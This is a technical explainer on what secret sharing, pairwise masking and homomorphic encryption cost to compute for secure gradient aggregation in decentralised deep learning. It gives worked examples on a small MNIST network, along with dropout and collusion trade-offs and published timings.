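# Secure gradient aggregation in decentralised deep learning: what secret sharing, lattice-based masking and homomorphic encryption cost to compute

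## Why gradients are hidden, and what there is to compute

Secure gradient aggregation is a family of cryptographic methods for training a machine-learning model on data that several parties, such as hospitals or phone owners, hold and don't want to share. Each party trains the same model on its own records, and the cryptography lets everyone learn the sum of the resulting changes while keeping each party's change hidden. The model is usually a neural network, which turns an input into a prediction using a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training measures the error of the predictions and computes a gradient, a vector whose entries give how fast the error grows as each parameter increases. A training step moves every weight slightly in the direction opposite to its gradient entry.

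*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name federated learning for the version with a central server. In each round the server sends the current model to a random selection of clients, the participants that hold private data. Each client trains on its own examples and returns an update, a vector of gradients or new weights. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and starts the next round.

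Decentralised learning drops the server. Clients form a network and exchange weights only with their neighbours in it. (Usage varies: Liu, Bastianello and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning*, call both arrangements decentralised and reserve "distributed" for the serverless one.) The standard rule comes from Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*. Client i, with weights w_i and a gradient g_i from its own data, computes

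w_i ← Σ_j a_ij · w_j − η · g_i

where η is the step size and a_ij is the share that client j's weights get in client i's average. The shares add up to one, and a_ij is zero when i and j are not neighbours. So each client averages its neighbours' weights with its own, then takes a gradient step. The order can be swapped without harm to the convergence analysis. Lian and colleagues cared about speed, not privacy. A central server must talk to every client, a decentralised client only to its neighbours, and on slow networks their method ran up to ten times faster than well-tuned centralised training.

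Most of the timings for protected versions of this rule come from two later papers. In *Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning*, Ghavamipour, Zhao and Turkmen (2024) connect every client to every other and take the gradient step before averaging, so all clients end a round with the same plain average. In *Privacy-preserving Decentralized Deep Learning with Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) connect each client to a random fifth of the others. When clients have equal weight in the average, only the sum needs protection, and anyone can do the final division in the open.

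### The example network

Both papers train the same small network on MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, which are the network's inputs. The network has two fully connected layers of 100 and 10 neurons, and each neuron has one weight per input plus a constant bias. The first layer therefore has 784 × 100 + 100 = 78,500 parameters and the second has 100 × 10 + 10 = 1,010, for a total of m = 79,510. Counting the same way gives 199,210 parameters for the MNIST network of McMahan and colleagues, which has two hidden layers of 200 neurons, and this matches their published figure. With 100 clients, all connected, every client needs the sum of 100 vectors of 79,510 numbers each round.

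### What a raw update gives away

Gradients can reveal the data they were computed from, although practitioners long thought them safe to share. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed that an attacker who has the model can guess an input, compute the gradient it would produce, and adjust the guess until that gradient matches the one the client sent. Their reconstructions matched images pixel by pixel. In some networks the attacker doesn't need to search. A ReLU neuron in the first layer computes z = v·x + b from the input x and passes z on only when it is positive. For one example that switches the neuron on, the gradient for the weights v is c·x, where c is some number, and the gradient for the bias b is c. Dividing the first by the second returns x exactly. In a batch, the gradient adds up the contributions of every example that switched the neuron on, so the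 division recovers an example exactly only if no other example switched that neuron on. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, subtract each recovered example's contribution from the gradient, which leaves more neurons with only one contributing example, and repeat. From one round of training on an untampered, randomly initialised network with 1,000 first-layer neurons, they recovered on average 94.7% of a batch of 128 ImageNet photographs. On MNIST they recovered 48% of a batch of 64 and only 1.7% of a batch of 128.

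The last figure comes from the setting closest to the example network, which Ghavamipour and colleagues train with batches of 128 and which has a tenth as many first-layer neurons for an attacker to exploit. A passive observer of one such round would probably recover very little.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, also judge guess-and-adjust attacks unlikely to succeed against larger, modern image classifiers and detectors, even when a client trains on one image at a time. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of the attack literature, call the threat to practical systems limited. Valadi and colleagues exclude closed-form attacks like the division above because they typically need a server that tampers with the model. But the passive attack of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi needs no tampering.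 It does need a fully connected first layer, which most modern image models lack but models for tabular data often have. On HARUS, a tabular dataset of smartphone sensor readings, it recovered whole batches of 64.

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot, also on tabular data, in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the weights each provider shared might expose patients' information to the other, and the project went no further.

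Without a server, each client's neighbours see what only the server saw before, and distant clients can learn private information too. *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet, 2024) treats each message that a curious client receives as a linear equation in the other clients' private values. The client knows the averaging weights, so over enough rounds it can often solve for the values of clients it never communicated with. Real training is harder to attack than repeated averaging of fixed values because gradients change from round to round, so the method has to assume that successive gradients are similar.

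### Secure aggregation, collusion and dropout

Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets a group of parties compute the sum of their private vectors without learning anything else about any single vector, though the sum itself can still leak some information. In the decentralised networks that El Mrini and colleagues describe, each client runs the protocol with its neighbours at every averaging step.

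The strength of the "learns nothing else" guarantee depends on the adversary. The protocols compared here all assume semi-honest clients, also called honest-but-curious, which follow the protocol but try to work out others' data from whatever they receive. This assumption excludes clients that send garbage to spoil the model. Colluding clients pool what they have seen, and the number T of colluders tolerated varies widely between protocols. Ghavamipour and colleagues assume an honest majority, while Xu and colleagues allow all but one of the clients in a neighbourhood to collude against the last.

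Clients can also drop out during a round, for example when a phone runs out of battery or a connection fails. The fraction of clients lost in a round is the dropout rate. A client that drops out before sending anything may just be missing from the sum. One that drops out partway through may leave behind a mask, a random-looking vector added to hide an update, that nobody can remove. Without a way to recover, the group then has to restart the round.

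Tolerating more dropout means tolerating less collusion. The usual remedy for dropout is to split a secret into shares so that any group of clients that reaches a threshold size can rebuild it. A group large enough to do this for a client that has dropped out can also do it to spy on one that is still present. With 100 clients and a threshold of 51, an example from Ghavamipour and colleagues, 50 colluders learn nothing, and the secret can still be rebuilt after 49 clients drop out. In the scheme of Xu and colleagues, the decryption key is the sum of all the clients' shares, so 99 colluders out of 100 cannot reconstruct it, but a single absent client stops decryption. They note that threshold sharing could replace the sum, which would weaken the protection against collusion.

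### What falls to the clients when there is no server

In federated learning, the server checks who is taking part, adds up the updates and broadcasts the result. Without a server, the clients must do all three, as *Decentralized Federated Learning* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2024) points out. Some designs appoint one client as aggregator for a round. In the protocols of Ghavamipour and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues, every client aggregates for itself.

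In the example, adding 100 vectors of 79,510 numbers takes 99 × 79,510, or about 7.9 million additions. A server would do this once, but in a decentralised system each of the 100 clients does it, for a total of 787 million additions. Additions are so fast that this hardly matters. The duplication is more serious for recovery, the step that turns hidden data into a readable sum by rebuilding secrets, regenerating masks or decrypting. A federated system can do most of that work on one large machine, whereas in a decentralised system every participant must do it, including the slowest.

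### Turning gradients into integers

Gradients and weights are real numbers, but the cryptography works on integers modulo some number p, that is, on remainders after division by p. It uses remainders because adding a uniformly random remainder to any value modulo p gives a uniformly random result, which carries no information about the value. Real numbers cannot be masked this way because they have no uniform distribution over their whole range.

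The conversion is called fixed-point encoding. Choose a number d of binary places to keep, multiply each value by 2^d and round to the nearest integer. Store a negative integer −k as p − k. After the sum, read any result above p/2 as negative by subtracting p, then divide by 2^d. This works as long as the true sum fits between −p/2 and p/2. If no value exceeds B in size, the sum of N encodings is at most N·B·2^d in size, so the condition is

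p > 2 · N · B · 2^d

Three clients hold 0.30, −0.55 and 0.12. With d = 4 they multiply by 16 and round, getting 5, −9 and 2. If values never exceed 1 in size, the sum lies between −48 and 48, and p = 97 is just large enough to represent it. The second client stores −9 as 97 − 9 = 88. The sum is 5 + 88 + 2 = 95, which is above 48 and so represents 95 − 97 = −2. Dividing by 16 gives −0.125, which differs from the true sum of −0.13 because of rounding.

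Now suppose each of the three clients holds 0.9 and p is only 61. Each value encodes to 14, and their sum, 42, is above p/2. It therefore decodes to 42 − 61 = −19, or about −1.19, when the true sum is 2.7. The clients can't detect this error from the arithmetic, so they have to choose p with room to spare before they start. Partial sums can wrap around as long as the final sum fits.

The modulus grows slowly with the number of clients. With d = 16 and values up to 8 in magnitude, 100 clients need a 27-bit p and 1,000 clients need a 30-bit p, both of which fit in a 32-bit word. Precision is rarely a problem, because rounding shifts the average by at most half of 2^−d. Xu and colleagues, who give a looser bound of 2^−d and say d is usually at least 13, found that encryption caused almost no loss of accuracy in most of their tests.

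### Four units of work

Once the updates are integers, nearly all the computing in the protocols comes down to four operations.

A *modular multiplication* multiplies two numbers and takes the remainder modulo p. When the numbers fit in a machine word, it takes about three word-sized multiplications, one for the product and two for the remainder. Secret sharing and computing masks from matrices consist largely of modular multiplications.

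*Pseudorandom expansion* stretches a short secret seed into a long stream of random-looking bytes. Two clients with the same seed get the same stream, so they can agree on a mask the length of the whole model after exchanging only a few bytes. The amount of computation is proportional to the length of the stream.

Lattice-based encryption multiplies polynomials with n coefficients. Multiplying two of them term by term takes n² modular multiplications, or nearly 17 million for n = 4,096. The *number-theoretic transform*, a Fourier transform over integers modulo a prime, reduces this to about 78,000. Each transform takes (n/2)·log₂ n multiplications, or 24,576, and the method uses two forward transforms, 4,096 pointwise products and one inverse transform.

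*Modular exponentiation* raises a number to a very large power modulo another large number, by repeated squaring and multiplying. Paillier encryption with a 2,048-bit key uses a 4,096-bit modulus, which fills 64 machine words. A 2,048-bit exponent needs 2,048 squarings and around 1,000 other multiplications. Each of these operations takes about 8,000 multiplications of machine words, including those needed to find the remainder.

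| Operation | Size | Word-sized products |
|---|---|---|
| Modular multiplication | one machine word | about 3 |
| Pseudorandom expansion | one mask for the example network, 318,040 bytes at 32 bits per parameter | next to none; cost grows with length |
| Number-theoretic transform | n = 4,096 | about 74,000 |
| Modular exponentiation | 2,048-bit exponent, 4,096-bit modulus | about 25 million |

By this count, one exponentiation takes as much computation as about 340 transforms, or 8 million single-word modular multiplications. These are textbook operation counts, and good software needs fewer operations. Ghavamipour and colleagues time whole protocols, and Xu and colleagues time whole stages, so neither gives a measured ratio between the running times of single operations.

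Xu and colleagues timed encryption at key sizes of 2,048 and 4,096, which allows a check on how the operation counts grow. Doubling a Paillier key should make encryption about eight times slower, because there are twice as many steps and each step handles numbers twice as long, which takes four times the work. They measured a slowdown of 6.4 times for the MNIST network and 7.7 times for a larger one trained on colour photographs. For their lattice scheme, BFV, the transform count predicts a slowdown of 2.2 times if "key size" means the polynomial length n, which is the natural reading, though they do not say so. They measured 2.15 times for both networks.

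The gap in seconds is far narrower than the gap in the table. At the larger size, encrypting an update for the MNIST network took 139 seconds with Paillier and 21 with BFV, a ratio of 6.5. One BFV encryption involves several transforms and other steps, and neither scheme's software runs as fast as its bare arithmetic would. The counts seem to be a better guide to how running time grows than to how long it is.

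### Phases of a round, and whose time it is

A timing can cover any of three kinds of work. Setup, such as generating keys, may happen once for the whole training run. Per-round work is repeated each time the clients average. Dropout recovery is needed only when clients drop out, and the time it takes can depend on how many do.

Xu and colleagues report one-off initialisation separately from the work repeated each round. With 100 clients, the MNIST network and the smaller key, their BFV scheme took 0.66 seconds to initialise. Each client then spent 9.96 seconds per round on encryption, 0.54 on combining ciphertexts and 15.04 on decryption, which together is about eleven times the 2.3 seconds of an unprotected round. Over a hundred rounds the initialisation time is negligible, but in the pairwise-masking protocol of Ghavamipour and colleagues, clients repeat this kind of work every round,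 drawing fresh keys and sharing them out.

Reported computation times may cover one client or all of them. Clients work at the same time, so the length of a round depends on the slowest client, while the electricity bill depends on all of them together. Xu and colleagues report time per client. Ghavamipour and colleagues do not say whether their figures are for one client or for all the clients simulated on their cluster. They report 20.93 seconds per iteration for their secret-sharing protocol on the MNIST network, which would be about 0.2 seconds per client if the figure covers 100 clients.

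## Packed Shamir secret sharing of the whole update

Threshold shares, the usual remedy for dropout, can also hide the update. If adding shares of different updates gives shares of their sum, the clients can add the shares and rebuild only that sum. Shamir secret sharing does this using only additions and multiplications modulo a prime p. Ghavamipour and colleagues apply it directly to every parameter of the model.

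### One secret in one polynomial

In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) built such shares from polynomials. Two points determine a line and three determine a parabola. In general, exactly one polynomial of degree at most T passes through any T + 1 points with different x-coordinates, and this also holds in arithmetic modulo a prime.

To share a secret s, a client draws T random numbers a_1, …, a_T between 0 and p − 1 and forms

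f(x) = s + a_1·x + a_2·x² + … + a_T·x^T (mod p)

The secret is the value at x = 0. Client 1 gets the value at x = 1, client 2 the value at x = 2, and so on. Any T + 1 clients who pool their shares hold T + 1 points on the curve, and Lagrange interpolation gives them the value at 0 as a weighted sum:

f(0) = Σ_i λ_i · f(i), where λ_i = Π_{j≠i} j / (j − i) (mod p)

Here i and j run over the clients in the group, and dividing modulo p means multiplying by the inverse modulo p. The weights depend only on who is in the group, so a group that rebuilds thousands of secrets needs to compute them only once.

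A group of T clients has one point too few to determine the polynomial. For any guess at the secret, exactly one possible polynomial passes through their T points and that guess. The client sharing the secret was equally likely to have drawn each of these polynomials, so the T shares reveal nothing about the secret. This holds however much computing power the group has, whereas the encryption schemes in later sections rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

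Shares can also be added. Suppose one client shares its secret using a polynomial f and another uses g. Client i then holds f(i) and g(i), which sum to the value of f + g at i. Since f + g has degree at most T and equals f(0) + g(0) at zero, clients can recover the sum of the two secrets from T + 1 of these totals without reconstructing either secret.

### Several secrets in one polynomial

Sharing an update this way takes a separate polynomial for every parameter, and each client sends every other client as many numbers as the model has parameters. *Communication complexity of secure computation* (Franklin and Yung, 1992) introduced packing, which puts K secrets into one polynomial. The client picks a random polynomial that takes the K secret values at K agreed positions. In *Armadillo* (2025), a protocol for federated learning, these positions are 0, −1, …, −K + 1, and the shares are the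 values at 1, 2, …, N as before.

To hide the K secrets from T colluders, the polynomial needs T random values as well as the secrets. Its degree is therefore T + K − 1, and recovery takes T + K shares instead of the T + 1 in ordinary Shamir sharing.

A small example has five clients, K = 2, T = 1 and p = 31, with all arithmetic modulo 31. Only clients 1 and 2 have updates. Client 1 packs the numbers 5 and 8, so it needs a polynomial of degree 2 with f(0) = 5 and f(−1) = 8. It draws the coefficient of x² at random and gets 4. The two conditions then give f(x) = 5 + x + 4x². Client 2 packs 7 and 3, draws 9, and gets g(x) = 7 + 13x + 9x².

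| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Client 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of client 1's numbers | 10 | 23 | 13 | 11 | 17 |
| Share of client 2's numbers | 29 | 7 | 3 | 17 | 18 |
| Total | 8 | 30 | 16 | 28 | 4 |

Clients 4 and 5 now drop out. The other three have the totals 8, 30 and 16, which are exactly enough to recover the sums. The interpolation weights for x = 0 are 3, −3 and 1, which gives 24 − 90 + 16 = −50, or 12 modulo 31. For x = −1 they are 6, −8 and 3, which gives 48 − 240 + 48 = −144, or 11 modulo 31. These are the right sums, 5 + 7 and 8 + 3.

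Client 3 alone learns nothing from its share of client 1's numbers, because for every possible pair, exactly one random coefficient would have produced 13. If clients 3 and 4 collude, they can cancel the random coefficient and find that 5u − 3v = 1 modulo 31, where u and v are client 1's two numbers. They still don't know the pair, but if they already knew one number, they could now compute the other. With a third colluder, they can recover both. Packed secrets therefore leak gradually between T and T + K shares, whereas a single secret in Shamir's original scheme stays perfectly hidden until there are enough shares to recover it.

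### A round without a server

With packing added, a round of the protocol of Ghavamipour and colleagues goes as follows.

1. Each client trains, encodes its update as integers modulo p, and cuts it into groups of K. It draws one random polynomial per group and sends client j the value of each polynomial at j.
2. Each client adds up, polynomial by polynomial, the shares it has received and the one it kept.
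3. Each client broadcasts its totals.
4. Once a client has totals from T + K clients, counting itself, it interpolates to get the K sums in each polynomial, and divides them by the number of contributors.

The broadcast in step 3 is safe because the totals reveal only the sum of the updates. The totals lie on the summed polynomials, whose random parts are sums of everyone's random draws.

The shares in step 1 must be encrypted in transit if anyone other than the sender and recipient handles them. In *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026), a scheme for industrial plants, a coordinator forwards the shares and sees all but one share of every polynomial. The plants' data stays hidden from the coordinator only if recovery needs every share, in which case the scheme could not tolerate dropout.

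Dropout in the middle of step 1 can make the sums wrong without any client noticing. Suppose client 2's share in the example reaches clients 1 and 2 but not client 3. Client 3 then broadcasts 13 instead of 16, and interpolation gives 9 and 2 where the true sums are 12 and 11. The clients can't detect the error from three totals. With a fourth, they could, because the four points would no longer lie on one parabola. But to get the right sums, they have to agree on whose shares to include before they add. In federated learning the server settles this when it forwards the shares. The algorithm of Ghavamipour and colleagues has no such step, and a real deployment without a server would need one.

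### What packing takes from dropout and collusion

Recovery needs T + K totals, so T + K cannot exceed the number of clients still present at the end of the round. If a fraction δ of the N clients may vanish,

K ≤ (1 − δ)·N − T

With 100 clients, 30% dropout and 20 colluders, a polynomial can hold at most K = 50 values. With 50 colluders and the same dropout rate, K is at most 20. If 49 clients may drop out and 50 may collude, K is 1 and packing is impossible.

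Correcting one wrong share takes as much redundancy as tolerating two missing ones. Interpolation with error correction, which treats the shares as a Reed–Solomon code, finds the right polynomial when S shares are missing and E are wrong, provided that S + 2E + T + K ≤ N. *RFLPA* (Mai, Yan and Pang, 2024) relies on this bound to tolerate clients that send false shares on purpose. With T + K = 70 and N = 100 clients, the group can lose 30 shares or correct 15 wrong ones. Semi-honest clients send no false shares, but a share that arrives corrupted or out of date also counts as wrong.

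### Counting the work for the example network

With K = 50, each client splits its 79,510 parameters into 1,591 groups, the last partly empty, and draws a polynomial of degree 69 for each group. It computes 100 shares per polynomial, or 159,100 in all. *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) computes the shares by interpolation, without finding the coefficients. The client places T random values at T further positions, so that the T + K known values fix the polynomial, and interpolates from those. Each share is then a weighted sum of 70 numbers, with weights that the client can compute once and reuse throughout training. That takes 70 modular multiplications per share and 11.1 million per update.

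Adding the received shares takes 99 × 1,591 additions, about 158,000. This is a fiftieth of the 7.9 million additions that unprotected updates need, because each client holds a fiftieth as many numbers from each of the others. The last step computes each of the 50 sums in a polynomial as a weighted sum of 70 totals, which takes 5.6 million multiplications over the whole model.

The same count for other values of K, with T fixed at 20, looks like this (multiplications in millions, per client and round):

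| K | Polynomials | Dropouts tolerated | To share | To recover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79,510 | 79 | 167.0 | 1.7 | 168.6 |
| 10 | 7,951 | 70 | 23.9 | 2.4 | 26.2 |
| 20 | 3,976 | 60 | 15.9 | 3.2 | 19.1 |
| 50 | 1,591 | 30 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 16.7 |

Packing 50 values cuts the arithmetic by a factor of ten, and packing just ten achieves most of that reduction. Sharing takes m·N·(1 + T/K) multiplications, a number that never falls below m·N, and recovery takes m·(T + K), which rises with K. The total is smallest near K = √(N·T), or about 45 here, and changes little around that point. A group that cares only about computing time could therefore stop at K = 20 and tolerate 60 dropouts instead of 30. The reason to choose a larger K is to reduce traffic, since the data clients send falls by the full factor K.

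Planning for dropout barely changes the amount of computation. If no clients dropped out, K could be 80, and the total would be 17.9 million multiplications, slightly more than at K = 50. Collusion has a larger effect, because tolerating 50 colluders alongside 30% dropout takes 33.4 million multiplications per client, twice as many as with 20 colluders.

If T and K grow in proportion to N, both halves of the work grow as m·N, so each client's computation should double when either the number of clients or the model size doubles. Ghavamipour and colleagues give the order of the work as nT/K for sharing and nT²/K for recovery, where n is the number of clients and T the recovery threshold. Neither expression contains the model size, so at best they describe how the work grows for a fixed model. The dependence on m is the main weakness of sharing the whole update. The masking protocols avoid it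 by sharing only a short seed or a short lattice secret.

### What faster polynomial evaluation saves

The counts above are for computing each share separately. Known algorithms can evaluate a polynomial at N points together in about N·log² N steps. Mai and colleagues use this result to show that sharing an update takes on the order of (m + N)·log² N operations when K is proportional to N. This saves work for large groups. With 1,000 clients and T + K = 700, the direct method takes 700 multiplications per share, while log² N is about 99. With 100 clients the figures are 70 and 44, and the fast method's constant factors, which such formulas leave out, probably cancel the saving.

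Smaller groups can use the number-theoretic transform if they choose the positions well. Suppose T + K is 64, with 20 random values and 44 secrets, and these 64 values sit at evenly spaced powers of a suitable number modulo p. An inverse transform turns them into coefficients in 192 multiplications. Another 64 multiplications shift the positions so that no share has the same position as a secret, and a transform of length 128 then produces more than enough shares in 448 multiplications. The total is 704 multiplications per polynomial, compared with 6,400 for the direct method. For the example network, this reduces sharing from 11.6 million multiplications to 1.3 million.

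Recovery is harder to speed up because dropouts leave gaps in the regular spacing that the transform needs. Clients can use weighted sums instead, which take 5.1 million multiplications at this setting. So computation for the whole round falls by a factor of two to three, even though computation for sharing falls by a factor of nine.

The transform described above needs a prime p for which p − 1 is divisible by 128. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses packed sharing to run neural networks on private inputs, and works modulo Mersenne primes such as 2^31 − 1. Remainders modulo these primes can be computed by shifting and adding, which removes two of the three word-sized products in each modular multiplication. But 2^31 − 2 is divisible by 2 only once, so this prime can't be used with the transform. An implementer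 therefore has to choose between faster remainders and the fast transform, and at 100 clients the two options take roughly the same amount of computation.

### Implementations

RFLPA, a 2024 scheme by Mai and colleagues, uses packed sharing in federated learning and also screens out poisoned updates, which malicious clients send to damage the model. The server trains on its own 200 clean examples to produce a reference update. Using only shares, the clients compute how closely the direction of each client's update matches that of the reference. Updates that point the other way get zero weight in the average.

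This test multiplies two shared vectors, and multiplying two polynomials adds their degrees. With 100 clients per round, 20% dropout and 30% collusion, Mai and colleagues chose degree 40 and K = 10. If the clients only had to add, K could have been 50. Even with K = 10, the products have degree 80 and take 81 shares to recover, but 20 dropouts leave only 80 clients, so strictly the setting tolerates only 19 dropouts.

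For a model with 1.6 million parameters and 100 clients, RFLPA took 3.41 minutes of computation per client and 6.68 minutes at the server in each round. BREA, an earlier scheme that shares each parameter in a separate polynomial, took 44.73 and 75.85 minutes. Packing accounts for only part of the difference, because BREA's test for poisoned updates also takes more computation. RFLPA with BREA's test took 13.60 and 31.77 minutes. The change in how clients share their updates made the client's work about 3.3 times faster, and RFLPA's own test made it another four times faster.

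RFLPA's published complexity formula predicts that a client's work will less than double as the number of clients grows from 100 to 400, but the measured time rose more than twelvefold, from 3.41 to 42.60 minutes. The formula leaves out the commitments and proofs that let clients check each other's shares, which may explain the difference. Semi-honest clients don't need these checks, so RFLPA's timings overstate how long packed sharing takes by itself.

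DisAgg, the 2026 protocol of Mehmood and colleagues, shares the whole update but with far fewer recipients. The server picks a small random committee of clients, and everyone else sends shares only to its members, who add them and return the totals. The work of sharing is proportional to the number of recipients, so with a committee of 25 in the example, a client would do a quarter of the work, provided T and K shrink in proportion. A small random committee may contain too many colluders or lose too many members, so Mehmood and colleagues treat the numbers of colluders and dropouts as random when they set the thresholds. For 100,000 clients and updates of 100,000 parameters, they report a speedup of 4.6 times over OPA, counting both transmission and computation. OPA, the best previous protocol, masks the updates and shares only keys with its committee.

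*TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) gives the most detailed recent timings of the arithmetic alone. Its system has 30 devices in six clusters of five, an edge server for each cluster, and a cloud server above them. Devices contribute only the sign of each gradient entry, plus or minus one, and each cluster takes a majority vote. The code is vectorised Python on a single processor core. For a model of 454,922 parameters, each round took a device 0.119 seconds, the edge server 0.074 and 0.070 seconds for its two tasks, and the cloud 0.282 seconds. These add up to about 0.54 seconds if the steps run one after another. When shares are missing or wrong, the cloud has to search for a consistent set, and its time rises to 2.4 seconds.

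These figures exclude 3.3 seconds of preparation per cluster, when the devices generate fresh shared random numbers for the vote. This can overlap with training, but it recurs every round. The setting is also easy, with no packing, polynomials of degree 1, and primes of 31 and 61, so every number fits in six bits.

Even so, the device's time gives a rough speed for this kind of code. For each parameter, a device computes five shares with one multiplication each, then evaluates a polynomial of degree up to 30 that turns the tally into a vote. That is about 35 multiplications per parameter and 16 million in total, almost the same as the 16.7 million for the example network. A prime of around 30 bits would slow the computation, since the processor can handle fewer such numbers at once, but the example should still take around a second or less per client. Ghavamipour and colleagues report 20.93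 seconds for this network, which fits that estimate only if their figure covers all 100 clients or their code is much slower.

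## Pairwise masks that cancel in the sum

Clients that mask their updates need to secret-share only short keys, not every parameter. Each client publishes its masked update, and most of the masks cancel when the clients sum these updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-known protocol of this kind, designed for phones that report to a central server.

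### How two clients agree on a mask

Each pair of clients shares one mask, a vector with one entry per model parameter. The lower-numbered client adds the mask to its update and the higher-numbered client subtracts it, so the mask cancels in the sum. Both clients generate the mask from the same short seed.

The seed comes from Diffie–Hellman key agreement, which lets two parties compute a common secret by exchanging messages that anyone may read. All clients know a prime and a base, say 23 and 5. Client 1 picks the private key 6 and publishes 5⁶ = 8 modulo 23. Client 2 picks 7 and publishes 5⁷ = 17 modulo 23. Client 1 computes 17⁶ and client 2 computes 8⁷, and both get 12 because both numbers equal 5⁶ˣ⁷ modulo 23. An eavesdropper who sees only 8 and 17 has to work out one of the exponents, which is easy modulo 23 but infeasible at the sizes used in practice. Bonawitz and colleagues use an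 elliptic-curve version with 256-bit keys and hash the result to get the seed. A large quantum computer could break Diffie–Hellman, but not Shamir's scheme.

### Why one mask per pair is not enough

If client 3 drops out after the others have masked their updates, the masks they share with it don't cancel. The survivors could each publish the seed they share with client 3, but some may drop out while doing so, which leaves more seeds to collect. In the worst case, the group needs as many recovery rounds as it has clients. Bonawitz and colleagues instead have every client split its private key with Shamir's scheme and distribute the shares before masking begins. Enough survivors to meet the threshold can then rebuild the missing client's key, combine it with the others' public keys, and regenerate its masks.

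This creates a problem when a client is slow but has not dropped out. If its masked update arrives after the survivors have rebuilt its key, anyone who has the key can remove the masks and read the update.

So each client also adds a personal mask, expanded from a random seed b that it shares out in the same way. With x_u for the update of client u and s_uv for the seed it has in common with client v, client u publishes

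y_u = x_u + PRG(b_u) + Σ_{v>u} PRG(s_uv) − Σ_{v<u} PRG(s_uv) (mod R)

where PRG is the pseudorandom expansion and R the modulus. For each client, a survivor releases either its share of the private key, if that client is missing, or its share of the personal seed, if that client's update has arrived. It never releases both.

### Three clients

The three encoded updates from the earlier example were 5, 88 and 2 modulo 97, where 88 stands for −9. Suppose the masks are as follows.

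| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded update | 5 | 88 | 2 |
| Personal mask | +22 | +60 | +9 |
| Mask of clients 1 and 2 | +40 | −40 | |
| Mask of clients 1 and 3 | +71 | | −71 |
| Mask of clients 2 and 3 | | +15 | −15 |
| Published value | 41 | 26 | 22 |

With everyone present, the published values add up to 89. The pairwise masks have cancelled, and the personal masks add up to 91. Subtracting 91 from 89 gives −2, which decodes to −0.125, the same result as without masks.

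Now client 3 drops out after handing out its shares but before publishing. The other two values add up to 67. Subtracting the personal masks of clients 1 and 2, which total 82, gives −15. The masks 71 and 15 are still in the sum, because client 3 never subtracted them. With a threshold of two, clients 1 and 2 can rebuild client 3's key and regenerate both masks. Subtracting them gives −101, which is −4 modulo 97, the sum of 5 and −9.

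If client 3's value of 22 arrives late, the others can add back 71 and 15 to get 11, which is client 3's update plus its personal mask of 9. Nobody else knows that mask. Without the personal mask, they would have got 2, the update itself.

### When survivors disagree about who is missing

Without a server to decide which clients have dropped out, a client's message may reach only half the network. Some of the remaining clients would then release shares of that client's private key while others release shares of its personal seed, and anyone who collected enough of both could read its update.

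A high enough threshold prevents this. Each honest client releases one share about the client in question, and each colluder holds two. If T of the N clients collude, at most N + T shares are available, while rebuilding both secrets takes twice the threshold. The update therefore stays hidden if twice the threshold exceeds N + T. Bonawitz and colleagues require the same condition against a server that lies about dropouts, and they add a round in which clients sign the list of survivors.

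Ghavamipour and colleagues give an example threshold of 51 for 100 clients, which meets this condition only if at most one client colludes. Protection against 50 colluders requires all survivors to work from the same list. Without that agreement, withstanding 20 colluders requires a threshold of at least 61, which allows at most 39 dropouts.

### Counting the masks

In the example network, each client expands 99 pairwise masks and one personal mask of 79,510 numbers each, or about 8 million numbers. Masking uses only additions, so R need not be prime and can be 2³², in which case 32-bit addition takes the remainder automatically. The other work is small by comparison. Each client performs 198 key agreements, half for seeds and half for encrypting the shares it sends. Sharing two secrets with a threshold of 51 takes about 10,000 multiplications of 256-bit numbers, whereas sharing the whole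 update by packing takes 11.1 million multiplications of smaller numbers.

Most of the work is in recovery. If d of the N clients are missing, each leaves an uncancelled mask with each of the N − d survivors. The group must regenerate d·(N − d) pairwise masks and the survivors' N − d personal masks.

| Missing clients | Pairwise masks | Personal masks | Numbers to generate (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
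| 0 | 0 | 100 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 900 | 90 | 78.7 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 80 | 133.6 |
| 30 | 2,100 | 70 | 172.5 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 50 | 202.8 |

With 30 clients missing, the pairwise masks alone require 167 million numbers. The first few dropouts add the most recovery time, and ten missing clients already make recovery ten times as long. The total peaks when half the clients are missing.

A dropout requires this much computation only if the client leaves after handing out its shares but before publishing its masked update. Bonawitz and colleagues assume in their tests that every dropout happens in this window. A client that leaves earlier never becomes part of the round. If a client leaves later, its update still counts in the sum, and the others rebuild its personal seed from the shares.

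Their server timings, from single-threaded Java code, are nearly proportional to the number of masks removed. With 500 clients and 100,000 numbers per update, the server spent 1.3 seconds unmasking when nobody dropped out, 61.6 seconds at 10% dropout and 142.8 seconds at 30%. That is 2.5 to 2.7 milliseconds per mask in all three cases. A client took 0.85 seconds, which hardly changed with dropout because clients only make masks and the server removes them.

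Without a server, every surviving client has to do the server's work itself. In the example, 70 survivors would each generate the same 172.5 million numbers, about 12 billion in all. At the speed of the 2017 code, recovery would take each of them about 4.7 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds when nobody is missing.

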